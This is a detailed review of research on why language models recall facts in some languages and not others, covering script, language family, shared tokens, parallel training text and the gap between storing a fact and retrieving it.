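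Newer models seem to contradict this. In the name-matching study by Liu and colleagues, the smallest Gemma model got 35% of facts right in both languages of a pair, and the largest got 64%. The study's measure of consistency rose from 0.51 to 0.78, but accuracy also rose, from 51% to 73%. If success in each language were independent, the rise in accuracy alone would raise the measure from about 0.34 to 0.57, which is most of the observed increase.

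### When ancestry and script point in different directions

Greek and English are both Indo-European languages, but Greek has its own alphabet. Indonesian belongs to the unrelated Austronesian family, but it uses the Latin alphabet and has borrowed many English words. If ancestry mattered more than script, facts should pass more easily between English and Greek. Blum and colleagues point to earlier studies that suggest the opposite. Greek was not very consistent with other European languages in OLMo, while in ECLeKTic facts passed between English and Indonesian more easily than between English and other Asian languages. (They attribute both results to how easily a model can tell which language it is reading.)

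Other languages follow the same pattern. Turkish isn't Indo-European but uses the Latin alphabet, and OLMo recalled about 37% of facts in Turkish compared with 17% in Greek, excluding facts whose names have identical spellings. Persian is Indo-European but uses a script derived from Arabic. Oji and colleagues suggest that the script may have made it harder for their model to match Persian names with English ones. Ifergan and colleagues concluded that script is a dominant factor in whether two languages share a stored fact.

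These cases are evidence against ancestry, but they don't isolate the effect of script. OLMo's training data may contain more Turkish than Greek, for example. The amount of training text probably also explains much of the result of Qi and colleagues' editing experiment, in which the false claim that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft spread from English to Spanish but hardly to Greek. The table, which includes two other edits and two other languages, shows the false answer's share of the combined score of the true and false answers. This share was never above 0.07 before the edits.

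| Fact inserted in English | English | Spanish | Vietnamese | Hungarian | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Adobe created IBM Connections | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Sandy Bridge was a Samsung product | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| RankC with English before editing | – | 52% | 49% | 26% | 24% |

The false answer overtook the true one only in the languages that were already consistent with English, and three other edits gave the same pattern. The edits didn't spread to Hungarian, even though it uses the Latin alphabet and Qi and colleagues chose facts whose names are the same tokens in all five languages. So a shared alphabet and identical names weren't enough for an edit to spread. They spread to Vietnamese, which isn't related to English, so common ancestry wasn't necessary.

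A simpler explanation is that BLOOM's 46 training languages include Spanish and Vietnamese but not Hungarian or Greek, so the model probably processed Hungarian and Greek questions poorly. Russian and Ukrainian aren't on the list either, so their high consistency may come from similar tokens producing similar guesses.

### One language in two scripts

Hindi offers a more direct way to separate script from language, because people often write it in Latin letters online. In *Towards Robust Knowledge Representations in Multilingual LLMs*, Arora, Jain and colleagues (2024) invented 2,063 named things and roughly 32,000 questions and answers about them. They trained a multilingual model, XGLM, on a different quarter of the questions in each of four forms: English, German, Hindi and Hindi in Latin letters. They then asked each question in the other three forms, and another model judged whether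 the answers contradicted each other. The table averages the two directions for each pair of forms.

| Pair | Same script | Similar grammar | Contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and German | Yes | Yes | 57.9% |
| English and Hindi in Latin letters | Yes | No | 71.9% |
| Hindi in its own script and in Latin letters | No | Yes | 72.3% |
| English and Hindi in its own script | No | No | 73.5% |

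A difference in either script or grammar was almost as harmful as a difference in both. This could mean that facts pass easily only between languages that are close in both. But 72% to 74% may be roughly the rate when no facts pass at all, since two wrong guesses don't always contradict each other. If so, the experiment can't show whether script or grammar matters more.

Shared names may also explain the results. The German text probably kept the English spelling of the invented names. For Hindi in Latin letters, a program converted the English text to Hindi and then into Latin letters, which would often have changed the names' spelling. English and German may therefore have been the only pair that reliably shared names.

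Arora and colleagues concluded that a model's consistency in distant languages probably comes from facts repeated in its training data, and that similar token representations allow facts to pass between close languages. They didn't vary repetition in this experiment, so their evidence for its role is indirect. Models contradicted themselves less about real things, which training data may describe in several languages, than about invented ones. A somewhat larger XGLM model contradicted itself on 39% of questions about real things in English and German, and on 58% in English and Hindi. They had taught the invented facts in a short extra round of training, which may explain part of the difference between real and invented things.

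### Changing only the name

*Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* keeps the grammar the same in its experiments. It takes English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaces the subject's name with its equivalent in one of 52 other languages. It then compares the model's most likely next words with its predictions for the original sentence.

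The researchers divided the 52 languages in three ways: by whether they use the Latin alphabet, whether they are Indo-European, and whether people speak them in Europe. In each case, consistency tended to be lower for the languages less like English. Script made the largest difference both in encoders and in models that only generate text, such as Llama. Models that combine an encoder with a separate network for generating text were less sensitive to all three factors. Experiments with French, Vietnamese and Armenian sentences gave similar results.

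Differences in grammar can't explain this effect of script, because the rest of the sentence didn't change. But a name in Tamil script might lead a model to continue in Tamil, which would count as inconsistent even if the answer were right. The three groupings also overlap a good deal, and the researchers didn't test any one of them while controlling for the others.

The models seem to have struggled to recognize the less familiar names. With Arabic and Tamil names, the hidden states differed from those for the original sentence about as much as when the researchers left the name out. In several models, the gap between these two languages and a more similar pair, German and Indonesian, narrowed in a middle layer and then widened again. In the larger Llama model, consistency recovered from the middle layers onward but met another bottleneck at the last layer, which resembles the late errors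 in LLaMA2.

Training that explicitly aligned words across languages eased this bottleneck the most. Code-switching helped too, and both methods worked best for languages in non-Latin scripts. Training models to follow instructions in many languages made little difference.

XLM-V, an encoder with a vocabulary of about 900,000 tokens, was slightly more consistent across languages than the similar XLM-R, which has 250,000. This result goes against the idea that consistency depends mainly on shared tokens. Qi and colleagues had speculated that a larger vocabulary would make a model less consistent, because its tokenizer would keep more words whole and leave fewer word pieces for languages to share. XLM-R was more consistent in its early layers, perhaps because of shared word pieces, but lost this advantage in its last layers.

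### A regression on reasoning models

*Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* tests several kinds of closeness together in more recent models. The researchers gave five reasoning models, with 30 to 235 billion parameters, the local questions in ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo. The researchers then fitted this formula to the results:

$$P(\text{correct}) = a + b_R R + b_S S + b_F F + b_L L + m + q$$

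*R* is the model's score, from 0 to 1, on a reading test in the language of the question. The test supplies a passage containing the answer, so it measures comprehension of the language without requiring the model to recall any facts. *S* is 1 if the question's language and the fact's original language have the same script, *F* is 1 if they belong to the same family, and *L* is 1 if they are the same language. Each is 0 otherwise. The term *m* allows for some models being better than others, and *q* allows for facts from some languages being harder.

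| Factor | ECLeKTic | MultiLoKo |
|---|---|---|
| Reading score (0 to 1) | +0.999 | +0.937 |
| Same script | +0.121 | +0.133 |
| Same family | Not significant | Not significant |
| Same language | Not significant | Not significant |

If a model reads French and Hindi equally well, its predicted accuracy on an ECLeKTic fact from a Spanish article would be 12.1 percentage points higher in French than in Hindi. If its reading score were also 0.1 lower in Hindi, the gap would grow to about 22 points. Logistic regression, which suits yes-or-no outcomes better, gave nearly the same effects of script, 12.4 and 13.7 points.

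The regression is better evidence than separate correlations because it allows for differences in how well a model understands each language. But it doesn't separate the effect of script very clearly from those of family and language. Seven of ECLeKTic's 12 languages use the Latin alphabet, and the other five mostly have scripts of their own, so a question in the same script as a Korean fact is always in Korean. The script effect is therefore an advantage for questions asked in one Latin-alphabet language about facts from another, and most of these languages are also Indo-European. The paper doesn't give estimates for family or language, so we can't tell how large an effect of either the data would rule out.

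The result for language is surprising because it implies that a model that reads German and Spanish equally well can recall a German fact as easily in Spanish as in German. However, Bajpai and colleagues found that accuracy dropped somewhat between languages with the same script, though weaker reading in the second language might explain this.

Translation could also inflate the effect of script. Obscure names often have no agreed spelling in another alphabet, so some questions may be ambiguous or wrong after translation. The researchers acknowledge this limitation of the regression.

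### Giving the model the original name

To test whether names cause the gap, the researchers wrote the first words of each model's reasoning, including the question's key name as it appears in the fact's original language. The control used the same words without the name. The table shows accuracy on ECLeKTic.

| Model | Different script: control → with name | Same script: control → with name |
|---|---|---|
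| GPT-OSS, 120 billion parameters | 19.3% → 20.7% | 24.8% → 25.1% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 26.1% → 28.6% | 32.7% → 32.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.6% → 24.7% | 30.1% → 31.2% |

The researchers report that supplying the name raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 points when they were the same. Before the models had the name, accuracy was on average 6.5 points lower when the scripts differed. Afterwards it was 5.0 points lower, so the gap shrank by about a quarter.

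Part of this gain may arise because the original spelling removes any ambiguity that translation introduced into the questions. The test also covers only the names in the question, so a model might still fail to write the answer's name in the right script.

The researchers also tried to teach two models to work out original names for themselves. Gemini generated examples of reasoning about what an oddly spelled name might refer to, such as "Dzeelda" in a Hungarian question, which means the video game *Zelda*. After training on 387 of these examples, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters improved from 18.1% to 18.9% on ECLeKTic. Its accuracy rose by 1.2 points in non-Latin scripts and by 0.7 in the Latin alphabet. Each overall score comes from about 4,600 answers, so chance could easily shift it by half a point. The gains are in the expected direction but too small to show that the training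 closed much of the gap.

Bajpai and colleagues provide indirect support for the role of names by comparing three kinds of test.

| Test | HAT score, same script | HAT score, different script |
|---|---|---|
| Local facts (ECLeKTic) | 79.1% | 61.7% |
| School mathematics | 89.6% | 89.1% |
| Academic questions that require reasoning | 79.0% | 80.9% |

If models simply had trouble reading other scripts, they should also have done worse on mathematics in those scripts. Bajpai and colleagues suggest that ECLeKTic differs because a model has to recall facts and match names across languages. The comparison is imperfect because the other two tests always use English as the original language. Some languages that share a script with English, such as Swahili, also have little training text, which may hide any advantage of a shared script.

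### Whether shared tokens must share a meaning

Languages with the same alphabet have many tokens in common that mean different things in each language. "Pie", for example, is a dish in English and a foot in Spanish. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, tested whether such tokens help or hurt. They trained 24 small models, each on English and one of six other languages. Of the tokens that occur in both languages, the models shared all, only the half with more similar meanings, only the half with less similar meanings, or none. The researchers ranked the tokens by similarity of meaning, using XLM-R to compare each token's average hidden state in the two languages.

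They trained each model in English on the sentence-judging task that Wu and colleagues used. The table shows accuracy on the task in the second language, compared with 33% for guessing.

| Second language | All shared | More similar half | Less similar half | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
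| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

Sharing any of the tokens was better than sharing none. In Spanish and German, which half was shared made little difference. In Arabic, sharing the more similar half worked almost as well as sharing the full set, while sharing the less similar half scored about 12 points lower. On a test that asks for an answer from a supplied passage, the Arabic model was exactly right 16.6% of the time with the more similar half and 2.3% with the less similar half.

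The more similar tokens had this effect even though they made up only 10% to 20% of the text. In Arabic and Chinese, many of these tokens are English words that writers used mid-sentence. So even languages with different scripts share some tokens, which can help a model connect the languages.

The study doesn't quite show that false friends are harmless. The "less similar" half is less similar only relative to the other half, and in Spanish it probably includes many tokens that mean much the same in English. In the more distant languages, sharing this half also made the models' hidden states more alike across languages for tokens with different meanings than for tokens with similar meanings.

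The low scores here without shared tokens are also puzzling. The Spanish score fell by 32 points, whereas Wu and colleagues' encoders lost only 1.1 points on average. The two studies used different kinds of model, and Kallini and colleagues suggest that longer training or a different model size might change their results.

Neither of their tests requires a model to recall a fact, and sharing tokens seems to help less with recall. When Gaber and colleagues gave English and Arabic some shared tokens that meant the same thing in both languages, the equivalence score hardly rose.

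### Tokens, names or common text

The experiments on cloned English in effect test one language in two scripts, and almost no facts passed between the copies. A lack of shared tokens can therefore block the transfer of facts by itself, at least in small models. A shared alphabet isn't enough to restore transfer, since spelling Arabic in Latin letters didn't help.

This may explain why grammar correlates so weakly with consistency in ordinary models. If two languages share few tokens, hardly any facts transfer between them, so grammar can make little difference. Grammar probably matters more once the languages share tokens, as in the word-by-word translation of Arabic.

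Ancestry predicts consistency less well than script in the studies that compare them. It predicts the wrong result for Greek and Indonesian, and language family had no significant effect in the regression. Vocabulary overlap is a plausible cause of the script effect, but the regression didn't include it, so we don't know whether it would predict any further differences among languages with the same script.

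In large models, some of the script effect could also come from facts repeated in several languages. Spanish film reviews, for example, are probably more likely than Korean ones to mention a French actor whom only the French Wikipedia covers. In the regression, this would appear as a benefit of the common alphabet. The reading score doesn't correct for it, because a model can read Korean well even if its Korean training text never mentioned the actor. Supplying the original name closed only about a quarter of the gap between scripts, so repeated facts could explain much of the rest.

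## Whether repeated facts make separate copies or bring languages together

Training on a fact in both English and Greek could help a model answer in Greek for two reasons. The model may learn the fact twice, once in each language. Or training on many facts in both languages may lead it to process English and Greek similarly, so that it can also recall in Greek facts that appeared only in English.

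Overall accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, because repeating more facts raises it under both. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 facts in English and 300 of them in Greek as well. Even if it learns each language separately, it will learn 300 facts in Greek, and repeating another 300 will raise that to 600. The explanations differ only about the facts that remain in English alone. As more of the other facts are repeated, Greek accuracy on these should rise if repetition brings the languages together, but stay near guessing if it only makes separate copies. These facts also matter most in practice, because a developer can't translate everything.

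### A small world of invented biographies

Blum and colleagues ran this test with invented people, each with a city and year of birth and of death. They also invented pairs of "languages", each of which is only a set of sentence templates made from random words. One sentence giving a birthplace reads "1922 cel 117 Aubrey Griffin top Barcel Portland", in which only the name and the city mean anything. The experiment worked as follows:

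1. The researchers chose a share of the facts, from 0% to 30%, to state in both languages.
2. They stated each remaining fact in one language only, and held back at least one of that language's templates.
3. They trained a small model, typically with two million parameters, on these sentences. They kept the number of sentences the same whatever the share of repeated facts.
4. They tested the unrepeated facts with the held-back templates and with the templates of the other language.

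On facts that appeared in only one language in training, the models scored over 99% in that language and between 40% and 100% in the other. Accuracy in the other language rose with the share of facts repeated in both. Repeating some facts therefore helped the models answer questions about facts that weren't repeated, which storing a separate copy in each language can't explain.

Even the weakest models transferred many facts, and some transfer took place when the text repeated no facts. Guessing would be right 1% of the time for cities and 3% to 5% for years, because there were 100 cities, 20 birth years and 30 death years.

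### When a model separates two languages

Blum and colleagues looked for what distinguished the better models by comparing hidden states at the token just before the answer. In one comparison, two models trained on the same facts, but 8% of the facts appeared in both languages in one model's training data and 30% in the other's. For a period early in training, the 8% model's hidden states were similar for sentences in the same language, even when the answers differed. The 8% model never reached full accuracy across languages, while the 30% model did.

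The language unification score measures this separation. For a fact stated in both languages, let *X* be the hidden states for its sentences in one language and *Y* those for its sentences in the other. The score is the average over facts of

$$\frac{\text{sim}(X, Y)}{\text{sim}(X, X)}$$

where sim is the average cosine similarity between sentences. If the sentences about Aubrey Griffin's birthplace have an average similarity of 0.8 within a language and 0.4 across languages, the score for that fact is 0.5. A score of 1 means that changing the language makes no more difference than changing the template.

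The researchers also calculated the score from gradients, which describe how each sentence would change the model's parameters during training. The gradient score is high when sentences in both languages would change the same parameters in the same way. Across training runs, accuracy in the other language correlated at 0.97 with the score from hidden states ("activations" in the paper) and at 0.94 with the gradient score.

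These correlations aren't circular, because the score uses repeated facts and the accuracy uses unrepeated ones. But the runs repeated different numbers of facts, and repetition raises both the score and the accuracy, which probably accounts for a good part of the correlation. Even an untrained model gets a high score, about 1, because it hasn't yet learned to treat the languages differently. The researchers therefore multiplied the score by accuracy in the original language when they used it to choose among saved versions of a model.

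### Informativeness and extractability

Blum and colleagues propose that a model separates two languages when it learns to recognize them before it learns the facts. They think two properties of the training data make this likely. The first is that language is informative, meaning that identifying the language of a text helps the model predict the answer. For example, Spanish text mentions Madrid more often than German text does, so a model that hasn't yet learned where anyone was born can predict birthplaces better by detecting that a sentence is in Spanish. The second is that language is extractable, meaning that it is easy to detect. Greek is easy to detect because it has its own alphabet.

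They tested informativeness by adding new people to the data. Suppose the data describes 60 people born in Bern in one language and 40 in the other. The balanced version adds 20 new people born in Bern to the second language, so each language has 60. The imbalanced version adds the same 20 to the first language, making the counts 80 and 40. Both versions contain the same facts, and the same number of them appear in both languages.

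Accuracy across languages was consistently worst with the imbalanced data. It was better with balanced data even when the text repeated no facts, so a model can get better at transferring facts without more repetition.

To vary extractability, the researchers replaced the usual tokenizer, which makes each word a token, with one that makes each character a token. Unlike a word from a template, a single letter doesn't reveal the language at once. They then compared two versions of the same sentences. In the first, the templates of both languages were in lower case. In the second, one language was in lower case and the other in capitals, so a single letter usually revealed the language. For any given share of repeated facts, accuracy across languages was highest when everything was in lower case.

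More templates also helped substantially, perhaps because they were harder to sort into two languages. Neither ten times as many facts nor ten times as much training helped, and varying model size from about 200,000 to 20 million parameters made little difference.

These results suggest that repeated facts help indirectly. When a fact is stated in both languages, its answer appears in both, so language becomes a poorer clue to the answer. A developer could get this benefit without translating anything, by adding Greek text about other people born in London. Repetition may also help directly, because the same name and city appearing in sentences of both languages is evidence that the sentences mean the same thing.

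### What the shared names and answers contributed

That evidence is available only because names, cities and years had the same tokens in both languages. These shared items make up about a third of the words in the sample sentences that Blum and colleagues print. The model only has to work out that a string of words in the other language calls for a birthplace, and it has seen that string many times with other people's names. It never has to match a name to its foreign spelling or write an answer in another alphabet.

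Some of the questions may need even less. One model answered every question about years correctly across languages but made mistakes on cities, plausibly because birth years and death years came from separate lists, while birth and death cities came from the same list. The model can learn which list of years goes with a given template from the other people described in a language. Each person has only one year from that list, so the name is then enough to determine the answer. For cities, the model also has to know whether the template is about birth or death.

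In the experiments with two copies of English, facts didn't transfer when the copies had no tokens in common, even when Gaber and colleagues repeated all the ordinary text in both. This is some evidence against Blum and colleagues' claim that their main findings don't depend on spelling the answers identically.

### Up to eight copies of the same text

Howe and Wingate also used separate tokens, and they varied the number of languages. They trained models with about one million to one billion parameters on English web text, divided equally among up to eight copies of the vocabulary. They call it compartmentalization when a model learns the same content separately for each copy.

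If a model learns eight copies separately, it learns each one from an eighth of the text and may need up to eight times as much training to reach the same result. In one example, a model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps with eight copies as with one to predict text equally well. The slowdown grew as training continued.

Models with more copies also levelled off at a higher prediction error, even though Howe and Wingate trained all the models for about 131 billion tokens, far more than most of them needed. In a model with 14.7 million parameters before copying, two copies added 0.15 nats of error, which means the model typically gave the correct next token about 14% less probability. Four copies added 0.31 nats, or about 27% less probability.

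They think the copies compete for limited room in the model. To test this, they trained a model on English together with a second vocabulary that contained Russian, a second copy of English, or random tokens. The model learned English less well alongside Russian or the second copy of English, but not alongside random tokens. So the second vocabulary took up room only when it contained something to learn.

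### Translating without sharing

Howe and Wingate then replaced part of the ordinary text with pairs, each containing the same passage in one copy and then in another. After reading the first half of a pair, the model can predict all of the second half by converting each token in the first to its twin.

The models learned to do this very well. In the 14.7-million-parameter model, the error on the second half fell below 0.04 nats within about 60,000 of a million training steps, so the correct token typically had a probability of over 96%. But in most cases, the pairs didn't help the model predict ordinary text in each copy, and they sometimes made its predictions slightly worse. The model could translate between the copies but still learned most of the language separately in each.

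The exception was eight copies, where enough pairs caused a sudden improvement. At one billion parameters, the penalty for having eight copies stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 nats when pairs made up a quarter of the data or less, but fell to between 0.19 and 0.24 nats once they made up half. With two copies, the case most like a bilingual model, the penalty rose from 0.15 to 0.24 nats as the share of pairs increased.

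Part of that rise may come from the length of the examples. The models read only 64 tokens at a time, so each half of a pair is about 30 tokens long, and a model trained mostly on pairs gets less training on longer passages. But this can't explain why eight copies improved.

Howe and Wingate don't have a definite explanation for why more copies help. Keeping separate versions may become harder for the model as their number grows, until sharing is easier. The effect of weight decay, a common training setting that pulls parameters towards zero, fits this idea. When pairs made up three quarters of the data, stronger weight decay caused a similar improvement with six copies but had no effect with five copies.

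### Copied embeddings and a contrastive loss

A model may fail to share because it can't, or because training doesn't teach it to. Howe and Wingate ruled out the first explanation in two ways. One was the test with identical starting embeddings, which removed the penalty for both two and eight copies.

The researchers also took a trained model with one vocabulary and gave it two, four or eight copies of its embeddings and output parameters. After further training equal to 2% of the original amount, it predicted text in every copy as well as the original model had. Solutions without any penalty therefore exist, and a model can stay close to them, but training from an ordinary random start rarely reaches them.

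They next tried to push the model towards such a solution by adding a contrastive loss on its hidden states for the same passage in two copies. The table shows the 14.7-million-parameter model's extra error compared with a single vocabulary. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the reported shares of this extra error that the loss removed.

| Copies | Ordinary training | With contrastive loss | Penalty removed |
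|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.160 | None |
| 4 | 0.310 | 0.228 | 26% |
| 6 | about 0.37 | 0.063 | 83% |
| 8 | about 0.42 | 0.067 | 84% |

With this loss, a model of six copies predicted text better than a model of two. But the failure with two copies was partly due to how the researchers set up the loss, in which the model had to distinguish each passage in the table from 31 others. When they compared 512 passages at a time, the loss removed about 43% of the penalty for two copies. This is still far from full sharing, and it required matching passages drawn from all of the training text, which real languages don't have.

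### English with Chinese, and biographies with questions

Howe and Wingate trained models with 87 million to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia to test whether real languages behave like copies. Some models used an ordinary tokenizer for both languages. Others used separate tokens for each, so even a number or a Latin name had different embeddings in Chinese and English text.

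The two kinds of model predicted text almost equally well, and the small difference shrank during training. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that small models learn English and Chinese mostly separately. The evidence is weak because the two languages share few tokens to begin with. If a model connected them in some other way, it could have done so with either tokenizer, and the results would still have matched. The training runs were also short and left the larger models in particular far from fully trained.

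Most of these experiments measure how well a model predicts text. One tests knowledge of facts, using two ways of stating them in English. The researchers invented 15,000 people and described their attributes both in short biographies and in questions and answers. They checked whether a model with 35 million parameters could complete the biographies.

| Training text | Facts recalled in biographies |
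|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Biographies and questions, separate tokens | 51.5% |
| Biographies and questions, same tokens | 18.8% |

The models trained on questions answered nearly all of them correctly, so they had learned the facts. They seem to have stored them in a form that worked for questions, leaving too little room for the biographies. Stating every fact twice made recall in one form much worse, as we would expect if repetition creates copies that compete for space. Unusually, sharing tokens made the competition more damaging. The researchers included enough people to make memorizing them all difficult for the model, so a larger model might have had room for both forms.

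### Why the two studies disagree about repetition

Blum and colleagues found that repeating fewer than a third of the facts could bring two languages together. Howe and Wingate found that two copies of English stayed apart even when pairs made up most of the text. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Blum and colleagues | Howe and Wingate |
|---|---|---|
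| Difference between languages | The wording around names and answers | Every token |
| Training text | Four kinds of invented fact | English web text |
| Where the repeated content appears | In separate sentences | Side by side in one passage |
| What the researchers measured | Recall of unrepeated facts | Prediction of unpaired text |
| Number of languages | Two | Two to eight |

The shared names and answers are probably the most important difference. If "Portland" is the same token in both languages, training on a sentence in one language also changes how the model produces that answer in the other. With the cloned vocabularies, the model has no shared tokens to start from.

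Blum and colleagues' explanation of their results also predicts that cloned vocabularies will stay separate. When copies of English have separate tokens, knowing which copy a passage is in rules out every token from the others, even though it gives no information about the content, since each copy has the same mix. Language is then a very good clue to the next token, and it's extremely easy to detect. Balancing the content of two languages won't change this if their answers still need different tokens, as they usually do in English and Greek.

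The placement of repeated text also matters. If a translation comes straight after the original, the model can predict it by translating the original word by word. This teaches the model which words correspond, but doesn't require it to store what the passage says in a form that both languages can use. If the two statements of a fact are in separate documents, the model can't translate one to predict the other, but it can still learn each one separately.

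*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* shows that a model can represent two languages similarly even when they use separate tokens and it sees no translations. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained small models on arithmetic in two languages, with different tokens for the numbers 0 to 112. Sums wrapped around after 112, as hours do after 12. When the models learned only addition, the hidden states for matching answers in the two languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.015. When they also learned to pick the larger of two numbers, it rose to 0.843.

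Riemenschneider and Frank explain this by asking how far the arithmetic determines which number is which. Doubling every number in 2 + 3 = 5 gives 4 + 6 = 10, which is also correct, so a model can't learn from addition whether a word in the other language means 5 or 10. There are 12,656 ways of matching the numbers that preserve addition. Knowing which of two numbers is larger leaves only the correct match. Subtraction identifies only zero, which is any number minus itself, and the models aligned zero selectively. Skills that depended on the aligned numbers also transferred better to the other language.

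Context should identify ordinary English words at least as well as it identifies the numbers in the arithmetic examples, since "celery" and "Tuesday" occur in very different sentences. Yet the cloned vocabularies stayed separate, so a model may not match two languages even when it has enough information to do so. The match may have been much easier for the arithmetic models to find because they had only 113 numbers to match and trained on the full set of examples 50,000 times.

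### Parallel text in larger models

Several groups have added or removed parallel text while pretraining models with more than a billion parameters. Their results are consistent with a model learning to translate without sharing much else between languages, but none of the groups tested factual recall separately from other kinds of understanding.

*Just Go Parallel* (Qorib, Li and Ng, 2025) provides the clearest test of whether it matters where translations appear in the training text. The researchers trained models on mostly English text, plus Chinese and Indonesian sentences with their English translations. In one model's training text, each sentence stood next to its translation. Another model's text had the same sentences, but with the English ones in random order. The first model scored 22.0 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, when translating from English into Indonesian,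 and the second scored 2.0. On English common-sense questions, the first scored 51.3% and the second 50.6%.

A third model was trained on the Chinese and Indonesian sentences without their English translations. The second model also had the translations, scattered through its training data, so comparing the two shows the effect of repeated content that isn't marked as translation. Adding the scattered English sentences raised the score for translating Indonesian into English from 5.9 to 14.7, but made little difference in the other three directions or on the English questions. Each result comes from one training run, but the gain is consistent with repetition bringing two languages slightly closer. Indonesian, unlike Chinese, shares an alphabet with English.

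Qorib and colleagues also found that a model can learn to translate in only one direction. A model that finished its training on translations from English into Indonesian scored 44.2 in that direction and 0.1 from Indonesian into English, so it had not learned a general connection between the two languages that it could use both ways.

Removing parallel text has a similarly narrow effect. Shao and colleagues measured hidden states to learn why removing mixed-language documents had harmed translation but hardly affected understanding. Halfway through the model, the share of words that were closest to their own translation fell from 69% to 55%, while the share for whole sentences fell only from 94% to 93%. These results are weak evidence about repeated facts, because an English article and a French article about the same person both stay in the data if neither mixes languages. The question-answering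 tests also supplied a passage containing the answer, so the model didn't need to recall it.

Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four English–Finnish models on text in which 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% consisted of sentences paired with their translations. By the end of training, all four models had aligned the two languages about equally well. The pairs may have sped up alignment early on, and they somewhat reduced the number of neurons that responded mainly to one language. But the model with no pairs also trained on text from the same collection of translations, so its text may have included many of the same sentences in both languages, unpaired, which makes the study a better test of pairing than of repetition.

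*How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on English web pages and machine translations of them into French or Swahili. Some models were trained on each page together with its translation, and others on the two separately. Average scores on tests of understanding never differed by more than 1.7 points, and neither arrangement was consistently better.

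Reading the pages together first and then separately improved translation. After 120 billion tokens, the model trained in this order scored 34.0 on translation between English and French, compared with 19.3 for the model trained on separate pages throughout. Their average scores for understanding were almost the same, at 47.8% and 47.7%. Understanding improved from 45.7% to 47.7% in Swahili but fell by half a point in English. The understanding tests include science questions and school subjects, which draw on facts, but also tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Huang and colleagues didn't check whether the models could recall in Swahili something they had read only in English.

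*PolyFact* measures recall directly, but in models that had already finished pretraining. The researchers continued training two seven-billion-parameter models on transcripts of talks in 12 languages, with the translations of each passage placed one after another. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Test | OLMo 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice facts, languages with much training text | −0.2 | −5.2 |
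| Multiple-choice facts, languages with little | +0.3 | −2.7 |
| Consistency of multiple-choice answers (RankC) | +1.3 | −1.2 |
| Facts without answer choices, seven main test languages | −7.5 | −8.8 |
| Facts without answer choices, ten other languages | −5.0 | −12.0 |

OLMo 2, a mainly English model, became slightly more consistent without getting more facts right. Qwen2.5, which was already multilingual, got worse on nearly everything. Both models' scores fell most when they had to write the answer themselves. The paper suggests that training on blocks of translations disrupted how the models write without erasing the facts they had learned. This explanation fits OLMo 2 better than Qwen2.5, because OLMo 2's multiple-choice accuracy held up.

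These losses don't show that repeated facts are useless. Talks probably state few of the birthplaces and capitals in the test, so the models were mostly learning how passages correspond, not reading the tested facts again in more languages. The extra training was also short, at about 236 million tokens, and came after the models had learned their facts. In Li and colleagues' experiments, alignment at that stage hardly helped recall.

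## Whether the fact is missing or out of reach

A model that gives Canada's capital as "Ottawa" in English but "Toronto" in Greek has learned the fact. Researchers who infer separate storage from such errors assume that the model has no Greek copy of it. Someone who thinks languages share stored facts can reply that the model has one usable copy but fails to retrieve it when asked in Greek.

To support this reply, a researcher has to get the right answer in Greek without teaching the model the fact. The researcher could change the prompt, let the model reason before it answers, or train it on other facts. If the model fails in every language whatever the researcher tries, the fact is probably missing.

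Recovering the answer shows that the model has the fact, but not that the two languages share a store. Suppose a model translates the Greek question into English, recalls "Ottawa" and translates the name back. The fact could be in parameters that only English questions use, as it would be if each language stored facts separately. Even then, the developer wouldn't need to teach the fact again in Greek.

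### Stored facts that models can't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to tell missing facts from unreachable ones in English. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and tested 13 models on each fact in two ways:

- **Encoded:** the model sees the Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and either completes it or answers a question about it. Success on one of these two tasks is enough.
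- **Known:** the model answers four questions without the passage. Two ask where Oasis first played and two ask who first played at the Boardwalk. It has to get all four right.

A model passed a task if more than half of its gradable answers were right, out of eight attempts.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall 26% to 34% of them. When they reasoned first, the share they couldn't recall fell to 11% or 12%. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, but at most 20% of those that weren't encoded. So reasoning seems to work mostly by finding stored facts, not by deducing new ones.

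The two definitions exaggerate the difference between storage and recall. A model that answered each question correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass at least one of two tasks for 99% of facts but all four for only 66%. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when the question reversed it. So its recall failure rate on ordinary questions was closer to 17% than to a third.

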